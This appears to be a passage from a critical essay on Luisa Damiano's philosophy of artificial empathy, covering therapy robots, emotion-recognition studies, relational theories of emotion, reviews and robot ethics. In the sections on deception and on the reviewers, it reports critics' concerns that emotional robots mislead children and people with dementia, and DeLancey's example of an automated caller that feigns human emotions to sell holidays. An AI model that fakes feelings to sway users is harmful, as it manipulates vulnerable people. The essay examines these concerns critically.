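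Maja Matarić of the University of Southern California, who builds robots to help patients through therapy, presented slides by telephone. According to the report on the Fondazione Bassetti website, she held that a lasting interaction requires a physical body rather than a character on a screen. The robot need not look human, because people's willingness to engage depends on how it behaves. It also need not be very capable, as long as it is credible in its setting. Unlike the ATR machines, her robots worked without an operator.

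One of them was just a video camera on a metal cube, with a voice. It asked patients recovering from conditions such as strokes to sort a pile of magazines. Matarić reported that the patients found it entertaining and often preferred it to nurses or orderlies. She also said that autistic children were enthusiastic about her robots, imitated their arm movements, and afterwards took more initiative with adults. She thought this was because a simple machine is easier to understand and predict than a person, which may reassure the children.

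Takanori Shibata of AIST, a Japanese research institute, presented Paro, a robot baby seal that he had been developing since 1993. He modelled its use on therapy with pets, which can be a hygiene or safety risk in hospitals and nursing homes. Paro weighs about as much as a human infant and has soft fur, large eyes and a warm body. It turns its head towards people and moves when they call its name. Its charger looks like a baby's dummy and plugs into its mouth. Early models could move around, but Shibata limited later ones to moving the head and tail to make them safe for small children and old people.

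Shibata said that Paro improved the social skills of people with Alzheimer's disease and of autistic children, and above all their relations with their therapists. He also said that in a few cases it had improved patients' immune systems, and that at times it had replaced medication. The account published by Fondazione Bassetti gives no figures for this last claim.

Two inventors make these claims about their own machines, and the reports describe no control groups. A robot seal is a novelty and usually brings a patient extra attention from staff, either of which could lift the patient's mood. To credit the robot, one would have to compare it with, say, an ordinary soft toy that staff introduce in the same way. The talks are better evidence that a robot does not have to look human to engage people, since they show that people can enjoy dealing with a talking box or a toy seal.

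### Emotional robots at Hertfordshire

Damiano next worked at the University of Hertfordshire in England, as a research fellow in the laboratory of Lola Cañamero, a computer scientist who models emotions in robots. There she could take part in experiments as well as visit them.

The philosophical side of this work used the same method as her research on synthetic cells, which was to understand something by building it. In *Constructing Emotions* (2010), Damiano and Cañamero consider when a robot can teach psychologists something about natural emotions, and apply their answer to research on how emotions develop. In *Grounding Synthetic Knowledge* (2011), Damiano, Hiolle and Cañamero extend the framework to life and social cognition.

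The experimental work was part of ALIZ-E, a European project on robots that could keep up a relationship with a child over several days. The project worked with an Italian hospital where children with diabetes stayed for five days to learn how to measure their glucose and inject insulin. The project used Nao, a small humanoid robot that cannot move its face, so the team wanted to know whether children could read emotions from its body alone.

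In *Children Interpretation of Emotional Body Language Displayed by a Robot*, Beck, Cañamero, Damiano and colleagues (2011) tested how 24 pupils aged 11 to 13 at an Italian middle school interpreted a robot's postures. The team had recorded a professional actor performing anger, sadness, fear, pride, happiness and excitement, and copied one typical posture for each emotion onto the robot. They showed each posture with the head up, straight and down, which made 18 poses. The children watched in groups of four and chose one of the six emotions for each pose.

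The team counted how many children identified an emotion correctly in at least one of its three poses. A child guessing at random would have a one in six chance each time, and so a 42 per cent chance of at least one correct answer. In *Interpretation of Emotional Body Language Displayed by a Humanoid Robot*, Beck, Cañamero and colleagues (2013) compared the children's results with those of adults from an earlier study.

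| Emotion | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pride | 100% | 88% |
| Fear | 92% | 92% |
| Sadness | 92% | 85% |
| Happiness | 83% | 73% |
| Excitement | 63% | 73% |
| Anger | 58% | 88% |

The children clearly succeeded in recognizing pride, fear and sadness, and they mostly confused happiness and excitement with each other. For anger, 14 of the 24 children answered correctly, when guessing would produce about ten, and a gap of that size could easily be luck. In 2011 the team said the children were "far better than chance" at reading the poses, and in the 2013 version they dropped the "far".

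Moving the robot's head did not make the emotions it displayed easier to recognize overall. Raising it helped the children recognize pride, happiness and excitement, while lowering it helped with anger and sadness. Fear was easy to recognize in every position. When the robot displayed pride with its head down, most of the children thought it looked angry.

Beck and colleagues suggest three reasons why the children did worse than adults at recognising anger, but could not tell which was responsible. The actor was British and the children Italian, the children were younger, and two in each group of four saw the robot slightly from the side, where an angry posture is harder to read. The task was also easier than reading a robot in ordinary life, because the children had only six labels to choose from and the team had selected the poses for being expressive. Most of the children were older than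 the 8-to-11-year-olds the project was for.

The team still used the poses in the hospital, where Nao displayed emotions as feedback while it played quiz and imitation games with the children. That setting is closer to what interested Damiano and Dumouchel than the school experiment, in which the robot held a pose, the children wrote down a word, and neither adjusted to the other. By the criteria Damiano had just proposed with Hiolle and Cañamero, Nao copied the outward behaviour of an emotional person but none of what produces it.

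The paper's wording is also awkward for Damiano. Beck and colleagues write that social robots must be able "to express their internal states", which is the view of emotion that Dumouchel rejected. He had teased roboticists for citing theories that did not fit their machines, and now his collaborator had co-written a paper with a similar sentence. Since the paper has six authors, this may mean little, but it suggests that the older view comes naturally to people who have to program a robot.

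### Back to Bergamo, and the special issue

By March 2013 Damiano was back at Bergamo on a fellowship in philosophy of science. Her group with Bocchi there worked on the epistemology of the sciences of the artificial. She uses this term for fields such as robotics, artificial intelligence and synthetic biology when they study life or mind by building models of them. The group brought together her work on cells and her work on robots.

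The group's starting date is uncertain. IULM University lists Damiano as its coordinator since 2011, but the biography that Fondazione Bassetti updated in March 2013 says that she "just established" it, and the 2013 paper on Nao uses the same words. The simplest explanation is that the group worked informally for a year or two before Bergamo recognized it, but the biography may also not have been fully updated.

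In 2012 Damiano and Dumouchel organized a session on artificial empathy at the International Conference on Social Robotics with Hagen Lehmann, a researcher at Hertfordshire. Lehmann had trained in psychology and computer science and had studied how primates and human infants use their gaze. He was working on a robot to help autistic children with social skills. The three then proposed a special issue of the *International Journal of Social Robotics*. IULM dates the issue to 2014, but their editorial, *Artificial Empathy*, is cited in the journal's 2015 volume, presumably because it appeared online first.

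In their proposal, also titled *Artificial Empathy*, Damiano, Dumouchel and Lehmann ask whether robots can experience emotions or only express them, a question the 2008 diary left out. They quickly move on to ask whether a robot whose emotions are pure simulation could still be a partner in an emotional relationship, and under what conditions that relationship would be authentic. They also ask whether handing over part of the care of old people, children and people with disabilities to robots means abandoning them to something false, and whether robots should imitate human emotional exchanges at all or develop their own kind.

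In their own article for the journal, *Towards Human–Robot Affective Co-evolution* (2015), they outline an answer. They propose treating emotions as relational rather than as essentially individual states. Robots and people could then produce new emotional processes together, and it would matter much less whether an emotion inside the machine was real or fake.

A son's visit may calm a woman in a nursing home, and so may a robotic seal on her lap. Both exchanges work, but only her son can worry about her after he goes home. A relational theory has to explain why that difference matters, or argue that it matters less than people think. Damiano and Dumouchel were by then writing a book on the subject, *Artificial Empathy*, under contract to Michigan State University Press.

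## Messina, Milan and "Living with Robots", 2015 to 2026

Damiano became associate professor of logic and philosophy of science at the University of Messina, in Sicily, in 2015. Her research group on the sciences of the artificial moved with her, and a University of Messina profile lists her as its coordinator. In 2021 she moved to IULM in Milan at the same rank, and she became a full professor there in 2023. Her IULM profile still listed the same posts in November 2026, including director of the PhD school and co-director of CRiSiCo.

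Her book with Dumouchel came out in French in 2016. The English translation, presumably the same project under a new title, was published the next year by Harvard University Press rather than Michigan State. Korean and Italian editions followed in 2019, and Peking University Press is preparing a Chinese one. In *Living with Robots*, Dumouchel and Damiano (2017) write about machines they sometimes call "substitutes", which have no single fixed purpose, act partly on their own and need some authority over people to do their work. A robot that assists a nurse is an example. The book also covers animal minds, cyborgs and military robots, but its account of emotion has caused the most argument.

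### From having emotions to coordinating them

In *Emotions in Relation* (2020), Damiano and Dumouchel reject the view that an emotion is something an individual possesses, as Dumouchel had in his 1995 book. To ask whether a robot can *have* emotions is to assume this view. They accept that if it were right, today's robots would probably have no emotions, and talk of emotional machines would be a metaphor or would really concern the feelings of their users.

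Damiano and Dumouchel start from the problem of how people choose partners before they do anything together, as children do when they decide who to play with. Economists who model coordination leave this problem out. They assume that the parties' interests partly overlap, then work out how the parties will act. Damiano and Dumouchel think people choose partners through affect. My manner towards you partly determines your attitude to me, which changes my manner in turn. Most of this happens through posture, gesture and tone of voice, without either of us noticing. They argue that it cannot be deliberate, because I would already need some attitude towards you in order to choose one, and I would need yet another to choose that.

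On their account, an emotion is a moment in this process that stands out, such as when the partners settle into a stable attitude, when that attitude suddenly reverses, or when one partner cannot work out what the other intends. Expression comes first, and the emotion results from it. Sadness is then a relational property, like John's being taller than Louise, which he cannot be by himself.

So they ask instead whether robots can coordinate affectively with people. Researchers can investigate this by observation, without first settling what a mind is, and the answer may differ between robots.

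Kaspar is a child-sized robot that researchers at the University of Hertfordshire developed for work with autistic children. Suppose a boy pokes it hard and it turns away. The boy hesitates, then strokes its hand. It turns back and smiles, and he laughs and starts copying its arm movements. On the usual view, the boy has had several emotions and the robot has displayed several that it lacks. For Damiano and Dumouchel, the two have moved together from hostility to a willingness to play. The boy's hesitation matters because the exchange changes direction there, and neither partner caused that change alone.

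One can also describe every step of this as a boy having feelings that a machine triggers. Damiano and Dumouchel cite Kaspar as a semi-autonomous robot whose range of affective coordination "can be quite large". But if a person controls part of what the robot does, some of that range may belong to the operator.

To show that the robot is more than a trigger, they return to the two standards Damiano had proposed with Hiolle and Cañamero, one for a model's behaviour and one for the organization behind it. Existing social robots reproduce little or none of that organization if it is an animal's internal emotional system, but many reproduce part of it if it is the loop in which two partners keep adjusting their expressions to each other. The same robot rates higher under the second definition because it is being compared with something different. Changing the definition is legitimate if emotions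 are relational, but the higher rating cannot then be used as evidence that they are.

Damiano and Dumouchel find some support for a relational theory of emotion in what engineers build. Some roboticists try to give a robot an inner emotional system, and others give it only an expressive face. A growing third group works on what it calls the affective loop, in which the robot times its expressions to the user's so that the user becomes more and more involved. Damiano and Dumouchel admit that these engineers have not stated a relational theory, and a company that wanted to hold a customer's attention could build the same loop without such a theory.

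### Robots as experiments on people

In a summary of the book for the Social Trends Institute, Damiano and Dumouchel write that every social robot embodies hypotheses about human emotion and social life, and that putting the robot among people tests those hypotheses. For example, a designer who gives a robot eyes that follow a visitor's gaze assumes that people will then treat it as company, and is wrong if they ignore it. Damiano and Dumouchel therefore call social robotics a "synthetic anthropology", which compares humans with machines as earlier researchers compared humans with apes.

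*Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution* (Damiano and Dumouchel, 2018) traces the uncanny valley effect to a mismatch between a robot's human looks and its movements. Damiano wrote this part of the paper, according to a note at the end. An object that looks nothing like a human being can still seem sociable if it coordinates its movements with a person's. Damiano concludes that behaviour does more than appearance to make people treat a thing as a social partner. She also cites studies in which users would not classify social robots as either alive or not alive.

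According to the abstract in Messina's catalogue, Damiano (2017) also concludes in *Living with robots* that there are no universal human characteristics for robots to copy, and that a successful robot has to attend to the particular person in front of it.

Most robots are poorly controlled experiments because each new machine combines a face, a voice and a way of moving, so no one could tell from its success which hypothesis was right. Damiano and Dumouchel also expect robots to change the people who live with them. They acknowledge that this is circular, since people come to understand their social world by altering it, and they call this circularity the challenge of the field. It will be harder for researchers to learn what people were like before living with robots, though they can still study how people change.

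### Do emotional robots deceive people?

Sherry Turkle, who has studied how children and old people live with such machines, thinks they deceive us by pressing our "Darwinian buttons", such as the urge to nurture, and so creating the illusion of a relationship. She writes that a computer's simulated thinking may count as thinking, but "simulated feeling is never feeling". She concludes that people should keep such machines out of human relationships altogether.

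Dumouchel wrote the main reply in the 2018 article. In her charge, Turkle assumes that people who treat a machine as a person hold a false belief about it. Dumouchel argues that we talk this way when a thing stops behaving like a dependable tool and we have to adjust to it, which requires no belief about its mind. A friend can warn you that the jigsaw he is lending you is "a bit temperamental" without thinking that power tools have moods. He is telling you to handle it gently and trusting you to find out how.

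The second part of the reply comes from the theory of emotion. An expression can be fake only if it ought to match a real inner feeling. Dumouchel traces this idea to Descartes, who placed feelings inside the individual and treated their expression as secondary. If emotions instead take shape between partners, a robot's smile is part of their interaction and does not misrepresent an inner state.

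Critics also say that a robot is just a sophisticated puppet. In 2020, Damiano and Dumouchel granted that robots are objects and that designers borrow from puppetry, but replied that these puppets respond, so person and machine keep changing each other's readiness to act. In their view, this makes the relationship limited but authentic, and people should not judge it as a poor copy of friendship.

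The jigsaw example works because both friends know what a jigsaw is. A woman with dementia may believe that the robot seal misses her when she leaves the room, and that belief is false on any theory of emotion. Damiano and Dumouchel say that treating things as persons will often lead to beliefs about their minds, "which may or may not be true". They have a good answer to the claim that all emotional robots deceive, but they have not shown that robots do not deceive small children and confused old people, the users Turkle worries about most.

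### What the reviewers objected to

A 2018 review by the philosopher Craig DeLancey, also titled *Living with Robots*, begins with Stacey, an automated caller who rings him every day. Stacey pretends to drop the phone, gives an embarrassed laugh, then tries to sell him a holiday. DeLancey thinks that Damiano and Dumouchel cannot explain what is wrong with this, because they reject the complaint that the machine fakes its emotions. They could answer that pretending to be human is a lie, regardless of what emotions are, but that would not cover a robot that is openly a robot and still flatters its owner for money.

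DeLancey's first objection is that everybody knows emotions can be feigned, since everyone has done it and we pay actors to do it. In 2020 Damiano and Dumouchel offer a test of sincerity that does not depend on a person's inner states. Citing earlier work by Dumouchel, they write that "sincerity is consistency", a stable point in a relationship. By this test a salesman's warmth is insincere if it vanishes when you decline to buy. DeLancey partly agrees, saying that we detect feigned emotions by comparing them with what the person feels and does at other times. But a man who marries for money and acts lovingly for forty years passes the test, and most people would still say he faked his love.

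He also raises the problem of solitary emotions, such as terror in a flood or anger at a cow that tramples the flowers. Damiano and Dumouchel's 2020 article contains a reply, though it does not mention the review. They argue that the other person need not be the cause or the target of an emotion, and that some of what we ordinarily call emotions may not be emotions in the scientific sense, just as everyday ideas about motion are a poor guide to physics. They say that the theory's conflict with common sense "is its force". But physicists were justified in overruling common sense because they correctly predicted things that it got wrong. A theory that sets aside terror in a flood needs similar successes, and this one does not have them yet.

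In another of DeLancey's examples, Tom and Steve are each alone, and an unseen observer notices that Tom is angry and Steve is happy, and will approach them differently. DeLancey takes this to show that emotions help people coordinate because they are internal to each person. Damiano and Dumouchel could reply that Tom's anger is left over from an earlier exchange, but if it stays with him and predicts how he will treat a stranger, it is an internal state. They could also accept that an emotion must include inner events and deny only that it consists entirely of them. That seems the most plausible version of their view, but it would mean that Kaspar lacks a necessary part of emotion.

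DeLancey's last objection is moral. The book compares life with emotional robots to our relationships with pets, or a child's with a stuffed animal. DeLancey argues that we owe a dog some moral respect partly because it has emotions, so if having emotions only means taking part in a relation like this, we owe the stuffed animal respect too. By 2020 Damiano and Dumouchel were distinguishing stuffed toys from robots. They class the toys with comfort food as things that regulate our emotions, and call robots affective agents because robots respond. This answers the objection about toys but leaves open whether we owe robots moral respect. The simplest reply would be that moral respect depends on being able to suffer, and that taking part in affective coordination is not enough.

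In *Paul Dumouchel e Luisa Damiano, Vivere con i robot*, Bianchini and Datteri (2020) reviewed the Italian edition for the philosophy journal *APhEx*. They praise its clarity and list three questions it leaves open: what the robotics of emotion assumes an emotion to be, how far researchers can rely on building robots as an experimental method, and what follows for robot ethics. On emotion, Damiano and Dumouchel would point to the account of emotions as salient moments in coordination. On method, they could cite the two standards for judging models, which at least require researchers to say what a robot is supposed to reproduce. Their work on robot ethics was still in progress, and both reviewers later joined it. In 2023 Bianchini, Datteri, Damiano and Pierluigi Graziani edited a special issue of the *International Journal of Social Robotics* on experimental approaches to robot ethics.

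### An ethics that goes case by case

Damiano and Dumouchel call their approach "synthetic ethics", after the method of understanding by building. They want philosophers to work with engineers while a robot is still being designed, study what happens when people use it, and write new rules where the old ones do not fit. They borrow Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, which involves paying careful attention to what is new in a situation. A typical question is how to design a robot that brings people together instead of helping them avoid one another.

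Their case against a general ban is partly practical. The projects that need ethical approval are typically those building robot therapists, trainers and carers, so a committee that condemned all social robots would stop these first. A ban also treats very different machines alike. The 2018 article compares robots that help autistic children practise social skills with sex robots that have a setting for simulated rape. If the only objection is that robots fake their feelings, a manufacturer of these sex robots can reply that the suffering is also fake, so nobody gets hurt.

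Damiano wrote the passage that answers this manufacturer. She argues that "raping a robot is still rape" because users treat such robots as social partners, even though the machine does not react as a person would. This is hard to accept, because rape wrongs someone who has not consented, and a robot has no will to override. She could condemn the product on the more modest ground that it trains its users to enjoy violence, a claim researchers could test. Her stronger claim also weakens the reply to DeLancey, since it treats the robot as something a person can wrong.

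Deciding case by case also requires a standard for telling good cases from bad ones. Damiano and Dumouchel refer to human flourishing and "sustainable" relations between people and robots, but define neither precisely enough to settle a dispute. Suppose a robot makes a widower happier, and he stops phoning his sister. Damiano and Dumouchel's question about bringing people together suggests that the robot has failed, but the widower may disagree.

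### Asking the roboticists

*Integrative Robo-Ethics* (Fleres, Veling and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of putting a philosopher in the laboratory. Damiano was the senior philosopher on the team. Antonio Fleres spent about three months in a British robotics laboratory in 2017 and a little longer in a French one in 2018, sharing the researchers' workspace and taking part in experiments. He also made one-day visits to two Italian laboratories in 2019.

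At each place he gave a seminar on a draft report that Mady Delvaux had submitted to the European Parliament in 2016. Delvaux proposed a code of conduct for robotics engineers and a new legal status, "electronic person", for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would make them liable for damage they caused. After each seminar the audience filled in a paper questionnaire. The 57 participants ranged from master's students to full professors, and three quarters considered themselves robotics researchers.

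| Question | Yes | No | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had you heard of the report before the seminar? | 42% | 56% | 2% |
| Have you met an ethical dilemma in your work on robots? | 33% | 63% | 4% |
| Can social robots pose real risks to people? | 47% | 39% | 14% |

The overwhelming majority opposed electronic personhood, though few explained why. When asked who is responsible for what a robot does, 62 per cent said that several parties share the responsibility, and 15 per cent said that they themselves, as programmers, are mainly responsible.

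Fleres and colleagues sorted the written answers about ethics into four positions. Some roboticists saw no special risk and compared social robots with cars, lorries or smartphones. Others valued ethics because it would make users more willing to accept robots. A third group thought ethics essential to the field, often because they worried about privacy or expected robots to isolate people. A fourth said that everyone should behave ethically, roboticists included. Many participants distrusted politicians, and one accused them of taking their ideas from science fiction.

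The study is useful as a record of what some roboticists think, but its percentages are rough. With 57 people, a difference of eight points between "yes" and "no" on risk amounts to about five answers. Fleres and colleagues write that a majority denied the risk, which their own figures contradict. At the seminar, participants heard about weaknesses in the Delvaux report before giving their opinion of it, which may have increased opposition to electronic personhood. Since nobody measured attitudes before Fleres arrived, the study cannot show that having a philosopher in the laboratory changes how roboticists think. The team recommends the practice based mainly on his experience there.

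In *Epistemologia dell'empatia artificiale*, Damiano (2024) sets out the basic elements of an ethics for the spread of emotional robots. In the subtitle, she proposes moving from an "ethics of limits" to an "ethics of possibilities". In the terms of the earlier articles, an ethics of limits would mean deciding which machines to forbid, and an ethics of possibilities would mean working out what good a machine could do and how to build it for that purpose. The two are harder to separate than the subtitle implies, because Damiano also sets a limit when she condemns robots built for simulated violence.

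### Statements of 2025 and 2026

Damiano's recent public work is still mainly about robots. She was due to speak in Milan on 2 October 2025 about the body, identity and technology in digital space, according to IULM University's *IULM starring at Milano Digital Week*. The following February, Damiano (2026) announced a session on how people and robots can live together sustainably in the call for papers *Relational Futures*. The session was planned for that summer's International Conference on Social Robotics in London, and her co-organizers were Fleres and Hagen Lehmann, both now at IULM.

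ScentDia, a robot project she developed with Mari Velonaki and Manos Gerakinis, was a finalist in the same conference's competition for innovative projects. IULM University's *ScentDia finalist in Grand Challenge of International Conference on Social Robotics 2026* (2026) describes its principle as "diversity rather than imitation". This principle addresses a question from the 2015 special issue, whether robots should copy human emotional exchanges or develop their own kind. In September 2026 she discussed social robotics and AI at an economic summit in Abruzzo.

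In a reference entry on artificial empathy, Damiano defines it as the capacity of artificial agents, "particularly social robots", to interact emotionally in ways that users interpret as empathic. The phrase originally named a research field. The new definition also relies heavily on the user's interpretation, although in 2020 she and Dumouchel had criticized roboticists for locating a robot's sociability in the user's perception. In the rest of the abstract, she returns to the older view and describes empathy as relational, embodied and distributed.

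The definition is wide enough to include a chatbot that consoles people, but Damiano does not appear to have taken a public position on whether chatbots or AI companions can be emotional partners. Her theory could support either answer. A chatbot and its user adjust their expressions to each other, often over months, which is what she and Dumouchel require of an affective partner. But the coordination they describe depends largely on posture, gesture and tone of voice, and a chatbot that only exchanges text has none of these.
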